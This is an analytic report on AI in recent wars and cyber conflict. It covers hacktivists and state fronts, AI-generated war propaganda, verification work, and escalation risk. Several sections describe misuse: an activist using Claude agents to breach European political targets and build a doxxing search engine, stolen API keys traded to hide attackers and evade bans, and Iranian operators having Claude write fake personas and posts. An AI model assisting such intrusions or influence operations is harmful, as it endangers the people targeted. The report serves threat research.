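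In The Star's *Ukraine ‘hacktivists’ fighting Russia on digital front* (2024), a spokesman called the IT Army's relationship with the authorities "unofficial", but it looks closer than that. Small Wars Journal (2025) reports that the group worked with Ukrainian intelligence to disrupt Russian security cameras while drones attacked oil refineries, although Kyiv Post attributes a similar claim to the IT Army itself. The group relies heavily on automation, but it has no well-documented use of AI.

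The pro-Russian group NoName057(16) floods websites in countries that support Ukraine with traffic. Its volunteers need little or no technical skill, according to Recorded Future's *Anatomy of DDoSia*. An American indictment announced in December 2025 describes the group as a state-sanctioned project, run partly by staff of an organisation created on the orders of Russia's president. The group allegedly published a daily ranking of its volunteers and paid the top ones in cryptocurrency. Police in several countries acted against it in July 2025, but a later British government warning, NCSC's *Pro-Russia hacktivist activity continues to target UK organisations*, still singled it out.

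US prosecutors allege in a second indictment that Russian military intelligence founded, funded and directed another group, CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn. The group at times had more than 100 members, some of them minors. It allegedly damaged the controls of American water systems, spilling hundreds of thousands of gallons of drinking water. The defendant in both cases pleaded not guilty. The US Justice Department mentions no use of AI by either group.

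Handala presents itself as a pro-Palestinian group, but the United States says Iran's intelligence ministry runs it. In March 2026 it wiped thousands of systems at Stryker, an American medical technology company, according to SecurityWeek. It also published personal details of about 190 people connected with the Israeli military or government. An email account in its name offered $250,000 for the murder of two people and claimed that the Jalisco cartel was helping. The Justice Department does not indicate that the cartel was involved, and the claim may have been meant only to frighten the two people.

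Check Point Research's *Handala Hack* (2026) found one file-deleting script that Handala had probably written with AI, judging by its structure and detailed comments, though these are only hints. The group did most of its work by hand. AI has also helped Handala without any effort from the group. After it leaked material from the broadcaster Iran International in July 2025, six commercial chatbots gave users the victims' names and links to the leaked images, according to RRM Canada's *Iran-linked hacker group doxes journalists and amplifies leaked information through AI chatbots*, a Canadian government report.

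The evidence is somewhat better for Ababil of Minab, a newer persona that probably belongs to the same ministry. Recorded Future says the persona reportedly used ChatGPT to refine a script for an attack on an American vehicle-tracking service in April.

Predatory Sparrow, which analysts link to Israel, attacked Iran's Bank Sepah in June 2025 and took about $90 million from the country's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The group sent the money to addresses from which nobody could recover it. TRT World calls the fighting that month a proving ground for AI but gives no example of AI use by Predatory Sparrow.

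Most of these attacks are simple, which may explain why AI is so rarely visible in them. Sophos, a security company, found early in the Iran war that most of the attacks hacktivists claimed consisted of defacing websites, flooding them with traffic or publishing personal details. A language model adds little when volunteers can already run an attack program without any skill.

### One hacker and 42 targets

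In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and their software suppliers. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and says the activist broke into at least 14 of them. The campaign was not part of a war, and Anthropic does not link it to any state.

The hacker took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, including information about people's political opinions. The hacker also stole lists of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from minors.

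The hacker then built a search engine for identifying supporters of one political movement and published it on the dark web. It held tens of millions of rows, many from earlier leaks by other people, so the 140,000 records made up less than one per cent of the total. The danger came mainly from joining the data. A party membership list alone reveals little about someone's address or health, but a search by name could now bring such records together.

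Anthropic says AI is turning low-level hacktivists into the kind of persistent, capable attacker that once needed a large organisation. The case partly supports that claim, since one person handled dozens of targets, wrote new tools during the attacks and organised far more data than anyone could read. But Anthropic does not say how skilled the hacker was without Claude, and some lone hackers managed a great deal before such models existed. In 2015 someone using the name Phineas Fisher, who claimed to work alone, published about 400 gigabytes of data from the Italian spyware company Hacking Team. AI probably helped GTG-50029 more by increasing the number of targets they could handle than by making any single break-in easier.

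A similar search tool has since appeared in a war. According to DomainTools, a site connected with a persona called MrHex was adding searchable records in early October 2026 that supposedly identified American and Israeli military personnel. It is unknown whether AI was used to build the site. The GTG-50029 case shows that one sympathiser could probably build a comparable tool without government help.

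### Access at someone else's expense

Companies that build software on a commercial AI model connect to it with an API key, a long code that works like a password. The model's maker charges each request to the key owner's account. A thief with the key can use the model without paying, and the maker's records show the owner's name. GTG-50029 ran the whole campaign on stolen keys for a month and switched among them, which mixed the attacks with the owners' ordinary traffic.

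Criminals now steal such keys to order. Brokers buy them and pass them to resellers, who offer cheap access to models and replace each key when it stops working. Other criminals buy keys for their own attacks. Anthropic says the thieves gain free computing power, cover for their activity and something to sell.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it, found AI keys among the data they stole from companies and used them to run their next attacks. One key worked for about three weeks, and in that time they broke into a French retail chain. In another operation, an affiliate reached the data of roughly 200 customers of a single software supplier by going through the supplier, and AI agents did nearly all the work. The victims of the wider campaign included an airline with tens of millions of passenger records.

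Buyers of AI access can also become victims. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, sold what it called discounted access to Claude but sent customers' requests to a different, possibly weaker model. The group also stole customers' Anthropic login details and sold them to other resellers, so someone who bought access to save money or stay anonymous might have supplied the market with another stolen account.

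A third actor, GTG-50020, attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says that every attempt failed, that the stolen keys came from its customers, and that the actor never broke into Anthropic's own systems. The company has an interest in making these claims, and outsiders cannot easily check them.

This market makes banning accounts, the main remedy in the Iranian and Yemeni cases, less effective. If Anthropic disables a stolen key, it temporarily cuts off a paying customer, and the thief switches to another key. Requests made with stolen access still pass through the maker's computers, unlike those to open-weight models run elsewhere, so the maker has a chance to detect misuse. Anthropic found GTG-50029 despite the borrowed names. But identifying the person behind the misuse is harder than finding it,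 because the first name in the records may be that of a company whose password was stolen.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's study *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It is a better guide to ordinary misuse than the hand-picked cases in Anthropic's September report, although its accounts are not a random sample either, because the researchers picked those with enough detail to analyse.

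They summarised each account's activity and matched it to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, producing 13,873 observations. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible harm. The score measures how worrying a case was and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

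| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Accounts that used Claude to develop malicious software | 67.3% |
| Accounts that used it to move from one system to another inside a victim's network | 6.5% |
| Accounts rated medium risk or higher, first six months | 33.5% |
| Accounts rated medium risk or higher, second six months | 56.1% |
| Correlation between technical skill and the rest of the risk score | 0.28 |

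Most users wanted help preparing an attack, and few had the model work inside a victim's network. The September report, in which AI carried out or coordinated most of the operations, therefore seems atypical. The few users who had the model work inside networks scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

The rise in risk is harder to interpret. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The typical account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, so the rise was not simply due to users trying more techniques. The researchers saw a modest shift from writing malicious software towards work inside victims' systems, which fits their view that the rise was real. However, a small increase in many scores can also move a large share of accounts across a fixed threshold.

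A correlation of 0.28 means differences in skill account for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the rest of the score. Less skilled users could therefore be nearly as worrying as experts. But the study includes only people Anthropic caught. If the most skilled users were better at avoiding detection, their absence could make skill look less important than it is.

### Whether skill still points to a state

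Anthropic says that the sophistication of an attack "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". It points out that GTG-50029, the ShinyHunters affiliates and the Russian espionage group all used similar AI agents to attack many victims. Investigators have long treated sophisticated attacks as a sign of a government and crude ones as a sign of amateurs, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

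The second half of the old rule was already unreliable, for reasons that have little to do with AI. If the American indictments are right, Russia was behind some very crude attacks, and Uren (2025) mocks Russia's state-backed hacktivists in the title *Dumb and Dumber*. Handala also uses fairly simple methods.

AI threatens the first half, the inference that a highly skilled attack came from a state. Experts drew this inference after Predatory Sparrow caused a fire at an Iranian steel plant in 2022, saying that such attacks are usually beyond activists. Suppose, for illustration, that states carry out 20 of every 100 attacks, and that 10 of those 20 are sophisticated. If only 2 of the other 80 are sophisticated, a sophisticated attack has a five in six chance of coming from a state. If AI raises that 2 to 20, the chance falls to one in three. That is still higher than the one in five chance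 for an attack about which investigators know nothing, so sophistication would still be evidence of a state attack, but far from conclusive.

The claim is probably right about the direction of change, but nobody has shown that the real-world change is that large. The 832-account study does not test this, since it compares skill with risk and not with who the users were. Anthropic's three cases show that criminals and activists can now work in ways that resemble a state's, but not how often they do.

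Good attributions have usually rested on other evidence. Check Point Research connected Handala with two earlier personas through similar methods and shared code. It also sometimes saw Iranian internet addresses when the group failed to hide them, which happened more often once the war began. The case against CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn rests on who paid for its services and on instructions from someone using a name associated with a Russian officer. Motive can also help, since a criminal gang would have kept the $90 million that Predatory Sparrow threw away.

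AI could also weaken some of these clues. Recorded Future warns that code written by a model may lack the traces of its author's habits, such as language and working hours, that link one program to another. Evidence from payments and orders should be less affected, because using an agent to write the code does not hide who hired the hacker.

### Retaliating before the answer is clear

Officials mistakenly suspected states of cyberattacks long before hackers had AI agents. In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into Pentagon computers and officials suspected the Iraqi government. Within weeks, investigators traced the attacks to two teenagers in California and an Israeli accomplice. Today a teenager with an AI agent could do more damage and look more like an intelligence service. If the teenager used a stolen key to access the AI, the records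 might first lead investigators to the key's owner.

Reliable attribution can be slow. The United States publicly tied Handala to Iran eight days after the group claimed the Stryker attack, but security companies had been studying the group for years. France took about four weeks to blame an Iranian unit for the attacks on freezers in its supermarkets. The Justice Department announced its indictment over CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn's attack on a Los Angeles meat plant 13 months after the attack, although it had obtained the indictment earlier. A government at war may want to respond within days, and it has much less information to use when the attacker has no known history.

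The uncertainty also helps states that use fronts. Under international law, a state is responsible for a group that acts on its instructions or under its direction or control, but not for one that merely sympathizes with it. DomainTools' *The Pro-Iran Hacktivist Ecosystem 2026* (2026) describes Handala's activity as closely aligned with Iranian aims even where formal command relationships remain unconfirmed. If a lone volunteer could plausibly have carried out an attack, a government that ordered it can deny involvement more convincingly. The victim then needs evidence of orders or money, which often comes from intelligence sources that it cannot reveal, so other countries have to decide whether to take the accusation on trust.

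A government that is unsure can choose a response that would do little harm if it were wrong. On 19 March the United States seized four websites connected with Handala, which a court had authorised and could reverse. Such a cautious response may not achieve much. By the end of September another persona was openly saying that Handala had given it material to distribute.

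## AI-generated propaganda and the investigators who check it

Most people follow wars through clips on their phones, and anyone can now use AI to make a convincing fake in minutes. Emmanuelle Saliba of the analysis firm Get Real said the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 was the first in which she had seen people use generative AI at scale, according to the BBC's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation*. Much more AI-generated content appeared after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026.

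### What the fakes show

Many fakes show battles that never took place. In June 2025 a fake image of dozens of missiles falling on Tel Aviv reached 27 million views. If every post claiming that Iran had shot down an Israeli F-35 had been true, Israel would have lost 15 per cent of its F-35s. In March 2026 *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops* (Dale 2026) listed fake videos of American special forces held at gunpoint, an American convoy inside Iran and a downed American plane on parade in Tehran.

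Other fakes exaggerate a real event. Copeland reports in *AI-generated Iran war videos surge as creators use new tech* that someone used AI to turn a photograph of a small cloud of smoke at an American base in Iraq into a picture of a huge explosion. On 1 March Iran claimed to have hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, while a fake video of the ship in flames circulated online.

Supporters of both sides have faked crowds. During the protests of January 2026, Iranian state media broadcast a video of government supporters lining an enormous flag. Recorded Future notes that it came from a TikTok post that the platform had labelled as AI-generated. In 2025, a widely shared fake showed Iranians chanting "we love Israel" in Tehran. According to Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*, the official account of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, later posted a video with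 AI-generated audio in which he urged Iranians to overthrow their government in Farsi, a language he does not speak.

Satirical videos can work as propaganda without fooling anyone. The best known come from the group Explosive Media, which mocks President Trump and Netanyahu as Lego-style figures. A representative said AI lets the group make a two-minute video in about 24 hours.

People can also deceive without AI. One F-35 clip from 2025, with 21.1 million views on TikTok, came from a flight simulator.

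### Who makes and spreads them

Anthropic banned three Claude accounts that it links to Iranian state propaganda bodies. One user worked for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which promotes Iran's message abroad through cultural attachés. Another belonged to a "cognitive warfare" command room in a seminary in Mashhad. Anthropic traced the third account to a senior official at the Bina Cultural Observatory.

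The users had Claude write campaign plans, operating manuals and fake personas. Claude also turned official intelligence bulletins into posts in six languages and made them look like the work of foreign writers or ordinary citizens. In one campaign about the 2026 war, the network attributed false claims to American research institutions, including CSIS and RAND. Other posts attacked the Bahá'ís, a persecuted religious minority in Iran.

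Anthropic has unusually good evidence of who these users were, because they hid their location but repeatedly named their employers in conversation with Claude. The evidence of their influence is weaker. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far a campaign spreads, because the content appeared on several platforms and was shared by channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guard. But many followers of those channels probably already agreed with the message.

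Anthropic also linked a similar operation to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group. The group's AI agent studied about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know AI was involved. A message from a familiar person may be more persuasive than a viral video, but Anthropic could not establish how much genuine engagement the operation attracted.

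The Iranian state's part in the most popular videos is less clear. Explosive Media says students run it, but a representative has called the government a "customer". Recorded Future found that state outlets redistributed the Lego videos almost as soon as they appeared. It concludes that the state very likely hires or co-opts such groups, though it found no evidence that the state makes the videos itself. Officials also post other people's work. Sikora and Bodnar (2026) report in *Iran’s diplomats launch a meme war* that Iran's embassy in South Africa drew 8.8 million views by posting a German content creator's clip of Trump singing about a blockade.

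Some people make fakes for money. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* explains that X pays certain users according to how many people see their posts, so someone with no interest in who wins can earn money by posting about an invented air raid. ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) describes two networks of about twenty X accounts each that posed as news outlets, parodies or the US military. One account had changed its name 69 times. Iranian embassies shared some of the posts, but ISD found no other link to a state and could not tell whether the operators wanted money or believed in the cause.

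In March, X said it would temporarily stop paying users who posted AI-generated war videos without a label, according to UNB's *AI-generated Iran war videos*. ISD still found unlabelled fakes with millions of views.

### What the view counts measure

Several monitors have published large totals, including ISD, the BBC, ASL19 in *Inside the Influence Network of Iran’s Diplomatic Missions on X* (2026) and the company Cyabra in *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online*.

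| Monitor | What it counted | Period | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | The three most-viewed fake videos it found | First week of the June 2025 war | Over 100 million |
| ISD | All posts by two pro-Iran networks on X | 28 February to 27 March 2026 | Over 1 billion |
| Sikora and Bodnar | All posts by about 150 official Iranian accounts on X | 28 February to 18 April 2026 | About 900 million |
| ASL19 | All posts by 98 Iranian embassies and consulates on X | 28 February to 10 May 2026 | Nearly 600 million |
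| Cyabra | One coordinated campaign on four platforms | Under two weeks in 2026 | Over 145 million |

These totals overlap, so adding them up would count many views twice. Most also include views of posts that had nothing to do with AI. For example, the most-viewed post from the larger of ISD's two networks listed the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

A view on X means only that a post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several views. A view also doesn't show that the post deceived anyone. One of the networks' most popular videos, of a missile attack on Tel Aviv, drew more than 11 million views with a label saying it was AI-generated.

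Comparisons over time also need care. Sikora and Bodnar found that views of official Iranian accounts rose about sixteenfold, from 55 million in the 50 days before the war to 896 million in its first 50 days. But the accounts also posted almost four times as often, so views per post rose only about fourfold, and a war would have brought them some extra attention anyway. Sikora and Bodnar also counted 76 million shares, or one for every 12 views, which seems implausibly high. The software may have included shares of other people's posts that the embassies had reposted.

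The Strategist's *What to learn from Iran’s outperformance in its meme war* judges that Iran did better than the United States, because the American clips targeted people who already supported the American side. The United States may still have had more views: the article reports that the White House press secretary claimed more than 2 billion impressions for the clips, which mixed the war with video games and cartoons.

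### Whether the fakes changed beliefs

Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN that the fakes were "landing hard" and that people believed them. He is qualified to judge how realistic they look, but he cited no survey showing that people believed them. Sikora and Bodnar infer from the engagement that Iran's posts recast the country as an underdog. ISD, by contrast, concluded that the two networks it studied were trying to amuse people more than to convince them.

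No published study appears to have measured how the fakes from either Iran war affected beliefs. Researchers could test this well by showing an invented strike to a random half of a group of volunteers and later asking all of them how much damage Iran had done.

Early in Sudan's civil war, supporters of the army spread a rumour that Hmedti, the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that any footage of him alive was AI-generated. Deepfake detection did not support the claim about the footage. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) cites a survey that included 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour began. Of these, only 52.6 per cent believed the video was real, while the rest distrusted it or were unsure.

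The survey found a lot of doubt about a living man, but it cannot show how much of that doubt came from talk of AI. Some may have come from other rumours that the man in the videos was Hmedti's twin. The result also measures only disbelief in real footage, not how many people believe fakes.

Accounts from Iran show that mistaken beliefs can be dangerous, though AI seems to have played only a small part in them. In June 2025, a resident of Tehran's Sattar Khan neighbourhood thought Israel had "nothing to do" with him, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), even though Israeli strikes had killed a 23-year-old poet and her family there days earlier. An internet blackout had left him dependent on state news, which played down the bombing.

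### The graves at Minab

After American missiles hit the girls' school at Minab, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad said it was AI-generated. Many of the government's opponents had good reason to distrust it, because it had spent decades dismissing evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication. But investigators later confirmed that the photograph was authentic, according to *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026).

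Once people know that convincing fakes exist, anyone can dismiss inconvenient evidence as fake, a problem researchers call the liar's dividend. Fakes made or shared by sympathisers make this easier. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found that a widely shared picture of parents bending over body bags after the Minab strike was fake. Zarah Sultana, a British member of parliament, had shared it. The deaths were real, but the fake picture gave people who denied them something to cite.

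People denied genuine images before AI could generate fake ones. DW reported another false claim, that genuine video of the Minab attack came from Peshawar in Pakistan. EDMO's *The first AI war* reports that at the start of the June 2025 war, people called authentic photographs from Tehran fake before the wave of AI-generated images arrived. The Peshawar claim is specific enough for an investigator to test by comparing the buildings in the video with those in Minab. But people can call footage AI-generated without giving any such detail, and the accusation takes far less time to make than to disprove.

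### How investigators check a picture

One fake satellite image supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone strike. DW matched the "before" picture to a February 2025 Google Earth image of an American naval base in Bahrain, in which even the vehicles stood in the same places. In the "after" picture, buildings had changed shape in ways that a strike could not explain. Although the image was fake, Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine satellite images showed damage there.

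Investigators also use detection software such as Google's SynthID, which looks for an invisible watermark that Google's image generators add. *AI War Fakes Create Chaos On Social Media During Israel-Iran Conflict* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the BBC used it to expose several fakes from the 2026 war. Finding the watermark is strong evidence that AI made or altered a picture, but its absence proves little, because many other generators do not add it. General chatbots are a poor substitute for such software. In June 2025, X's chatbot, Grok, repeatedly identified a fake video of missile trucks leaving a mountain as real.

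### Searching archives and counting the dead

AI can also help investigators find evidence they would otherwise miss. The best-documented examples come from earlier wars. Mnemonic, a Berlin organisation that preserves videos from Syria and Yemen, has far more footage than its staff can watch. It worked with the technologist Adam Harvey, whose VFRAME project trains software to recognise cluster munitions. Real pictures of these weapons were scarce, so Harvey trained the software partly on computer-generated images. The software marks possible munitions, and a person then has to establish what the video shows and where and when it was filmed.

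Several groups recording casualties may list the same victim under different spellings. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, an American non-profit, had people judge whether sample pairs of Syrian records described the same person. A machine-learning model trained on those judgements then classified the rest. The group used this method to produce the count of 191,369 documented killings that the United Nations published in 2014. Such a model can merge two people who share a name or count one person twice, and it cannot identify deaths that nobody recorded.

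In a December 2023 investigation, The New York Times examined whether Israel had dropped 2,000-pound bombs in areas of southern Gaza where it had told civilians to go for safety. The newspaper gave an unusually clear account of its errors in the investigation.

The reporters first had an AI tool scan satellite images for craters, and it marked more than 1,600 possible ones. They then checked every mark by hand and removed false alarms, including shadows, water towers and craters from an earlier conflict. They measured the remaining craters and kept those at least about 40 feet across, a size that experts said usually only a 2,000-pound bomb produces. They ended with 208 craters, some of which they had found in drone footage.

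Many of the discarded marks were real craters that were too small, so seven out of eight marks were not errors. The reporters thought they had probably missed many cases, because they had few satellite images and such bombs do not always leave the same crater, so 208 is better read as a minimum than a full count. The method could not show whom the bombs killed or what the pilots had meant to hit.

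This is much the same kind of software that Project Maven uses to find vehicles, but its mistakes do far less harm. If the tool mistakes a water tower for a crater, a reporter loses a minute checking it. The newspaper could also wait until someone had reviewed every mark.

### Why outsiders have to do this work

Armies have better evidence about their strikes than any outsider, such as the target file, the pilot's video and the choice of weapon, but they rarely publish it. When the New York Times asked about the bombs in southern Gaza, an Israeli military spokesman said such questions would be looked into at a later stage. Without Airwars' records, no one could have independently compared civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven.

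Outsiders had a likely explanation for the strike on the school at Minab months before officials gave a detailed one. Four days after the strike, Michigan Public (2026) quoted an analyst who had used satellite images to show that the school had long been walled off from the naval base. A neighbouring clinic had been behind its own wall since 2022 or 2023. He thought the strike was more likely an error than the deliberate attack Iran alleged, and nothing suggests that he needed AI to reach that view. Anonymous officials did not confirm the error until September.

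Outside investigators still depend on people near an attack to record it, which can be dangerous. During Iran's crackdown in January 2026, guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had footage of the protests. One witness in Shiraz photographed only the blood on the pavement, because raising the phone higher might have attracted attention. Alimardani and Rigot recommend apps that attach proof of origin to a picture when someone takes it and let witnesses control any data that could identify them.

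The Human Rights Activists News Agency, which monitors abuses in Iran, has since compiled a 1,350-page record of the crackdown that lists victims by name. Such a list is harder to dismiss as AI-generated than a photograph, because relatives, neighbours and burial records can confirm who died.

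## Effects on speed, escalation and the course of wars

AI helped American and Israeli forces hit 13,000 targets in Iran within a month, but nine months after the first strikes neither side had won. That makes Iran the best available test of the claim that faster targeting wins wars. Two other common claims, that AI makes crises less stable and that AI advisers push leaders towards escalation, are based mostly on theory and simulations.

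### A fast opening and a long stalemate

The United States and Iran agreed a ceasefire in April and a memorandum of understanding in June. The memorandum soon broke down over the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). At one point the two sides agreed to stop retaliatory attacks and let ships pass safely, according to a US official quoted in RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*. But at the start of December tankers were still hitting mines, the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, and Qatar was trying to restart talks.

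The bombing did not resolve the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. Intelligence reports suggest that much of Iran's highly enriched uranium is probably buried inside a fortified mountain near Natanz, two unnamed officials said in Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026). Another European official said the campaign had "achieved the opposite of what was intended" by strengthening Iran's hardliners. A US official was far more positive, saying that economic pressure was devastating Iran, but the US official's argument rested more on the blockade than on the air strikes. Trump had reportedly become convinced that more bombing would not change the outcome.

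The war has also created political and military problems for the United States. After the Republicans lost the Senate in November, Vice President JD Vance wrote that "the reason we lost is the war", according to JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026). Trump said he would do it again. Al Bayan's *ترامب نحو إبرام اتفاق دائم مع إيران يضمن عدم حصولها على سلاح نووي* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that US Central Command had warned that keeping its forces in the region into 2027 could make them less ready for other threats. A US military official denied that the command had said time was running out.

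Speed may still have helped, since a slower campaign might have given Iran time to hide more of its missile launchers, and more Americans might have died. But the bombing before the ceasefire took up at most two of the nine months. Faster bombing could have shortened the war only slightly, unless it also changed what Iran's leaders were willing to accept.

### Why better weapons may not decide a war

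Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues that force employment, the way armies use their forces, explains the results of battles better than their technology does. In his 2004 book *Military Power*, he describes how well-trained troops survive modern firepower by spreading out, using cover, and keeping reserves well behind the front. More accurate weapons are of limited use when the attacker cannot find these troops.

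In March 2002, American-led forces attacked al-Qaeda fighters in Afghanistan's Shah-i-Kot valley after an intensive search of a small area with drones, satellites and other sensors. Biddle found that the search had located fewer than half of the enemy positions that the Americans eventually identified. Today's image-recognition software might find more, but fighters can learn to hide from it, as both armies in Ukraine have done with decoys and camouflage.

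In a 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs, Biddle similarly argued that the defenders' preparation had mattered more in Ukraine than the new technology. Some offensives there had broken through while others had failed, although the armies used much the same weapons in both. The essay came before AI guidance spread to many drones, so it does not show how much that guidance has changed the war since.

Biddle's theory is mainly about land battles, and the United States fought Iran mostly from the air, so political scientist Robert Pape's 1996 book *Bombing to Win* is more relevant. Pape studied air campaigns since the First World War and concluded that hurting civilians or killing leaders by bombing rarely makes a government give in. He thought bombing worked better when it prevented an enemy from carrying out its military strategy. That is hard in the Strait of Hormuz, because a few mines can keep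 ships away even after an air force has destroyed thousands of other targets.

Economist Avi Goldfarb and political scientist Jon Lindsay explain in a 2022 article why AI may not remove this problem. AI makes predictions easier to produce, which makes good data and human judgement more important. Maven can help staff predict which building is a command post, but people still have to decide which concessions from Iran would justify ending the war.

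Speed can still decide a war when destroying a limited set of targets achieves most of what an attacker wants. On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Egypt's army then had to fight in open desert without air cover, and Israel won the war within six days. In Iran, by contrast, the United States wants an agreement, which it cannot get without the consent of Iran's leaders, however many targets it hits.

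### How AI could make a crisis more dangerous

A crisis is stable when neither side thinks it would gain by striking first. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described how this stability can break down even when nobody wants a war. Each side may attack because it fears the other is about to, and each side's preparations give the other more reason to fear an attack.

AI could increase this fear by making nuclear weapons easier to find. Some countries put missiles on trucks and move them around so that an enemy cannot destroy them all at once. In the invented example below, a country has 20 of these launchers, and an attacker has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each one.

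| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

Even at 99 per cent, the attacker runs an 18 per cent risk that at least one launcher survives to fire back, which a cautious leader would not accept. But the defender doesn't know which row applies. If it fears the bottom one, it may disperse its missiles early in a crisis, let local officers launch them, or plan to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack. Each of these steps makes an accidental nuclear war more likely, and the defender could take them even if the attacker's AI is much worse than feared.

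The calculation also assumes that the attacker's failures are unrelated. One unknown tunnel or one convincing type of decoy could save several launchers at once. If the chance of destroying each launcher stays the same, linked failures make it more likely that none survives, but a failed attack would leave more launchers to fire back. In the extreme case, where all 20 strikes succeed or fail together, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher would face only a 1 per cent risk of retaliation, but from all 20 launchers.

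Another danger is that leaders will allow less time to check a warning. They already have little, because an intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the satellite alarm.

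AI could help an officer in Petrov's position by comparing data from many sensors within seconds, which would leave more time to think. But it would make things worse if leaders responded by shortening the time for a decision. Developers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train such a system on, so they would have to rely on simulations and missile tests. Because real attacks are so rare, almost every alarm would be false even if the system was very accurate.

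Automated systems could also react to each other before people can intervene. Suppose one navy programs its drone boats to follow any vessel that comes close, and a rival programs its own boats to jam any vessel that follows them. If the first navy's boats treat jamming as an attack, a chance meeting could lead to shooting within seconds. Each rule looks reasonable on its own, and the navies may not know each other's rules.

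On 6 May 2010, trading programs on the American stock market helped push the Dow Jones index down by nearly 1,000 points within minutes, though it recovered most of the loss by the end of the hour. Paul Scharre, who has warned of a similar "flash war", points out that no referee can halt a battle the way an exchange can halt trading. In a wargame that RAND researchers published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the human players had not intended. But this was a single exercise, and no known war has started this way.

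A Ukrainian attack in June 2025 partly tested the fear of a first strike. Drones hidden in trucks attacked Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Ukrainian officials said some of the drones used AI when they lost their signal. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which is mildly reassuring, but it still had its missiles and submarines and could not have doubted its ability to retaliate. A country with a small arsenal might have reacted differently.

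### When better surveillance reassures

Better surveillance can also calm a crisis by showing that an enemy is weaker or less prepared than feared. In the late 1950s, Americans worried that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. After spy satellites photographed Soviet territory, US intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers in 1961 to between 10 and 25. The two countries later relied on satellites to check compliance with their arms control agreements, and in 1972 they promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

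AI could extend this kind of checking because it can compare far more images than people can. Whether that reassures the other side depends mainly on how old the images are. A week-old image can be used to count mobile launchers but is nearly useless for targeting them, since they will have moved. Continuous tracking is much more useful for a first strike. Better surveillance is therefore most likely to reassure countries whose weapons could survive a first strike despite it, such as those with missile submarines that are hard to find at sea.

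Accurate information does not guarantee peace either. American intelligence saw Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine in 2022, and Washington publicised them. Russia invaded anyway.

### Promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently. By August 2026 seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made some commitment of this kind, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The exceptions were Israel, which does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons, and North Korea.

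The Lima statement is short, has no provision for inspections and covers only the final decision. AI could still filter the warnings that reach a president, estimate what the enemy intends and draft the options while the president formally remained in control. Minab showed that a formal human decision can be a weak safeguard when the people making it rely on old data.

Governments may also have a reason to break such promises. Payne notes in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) that, in recent experiments, automated systems seemed to make nuclear threats more credible because they left people with less control. A leader who cannot stop a retaliation need not convince anyone that he would order it. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system followed this logic and was designed to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed the leadership.

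*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control could not realistically be enforced if armies used today's models, because no method can verify whether a model will make catastrophic decisions. This claim is too broad, because arms control has usually limited things that inspectors can count, such as missiles, and has never required proof of what a leader would do in a crisis. The argument is stronger when applied to promises about AI itself, since an inspector could watch an officer turn a launch key without learning which software had advised him.

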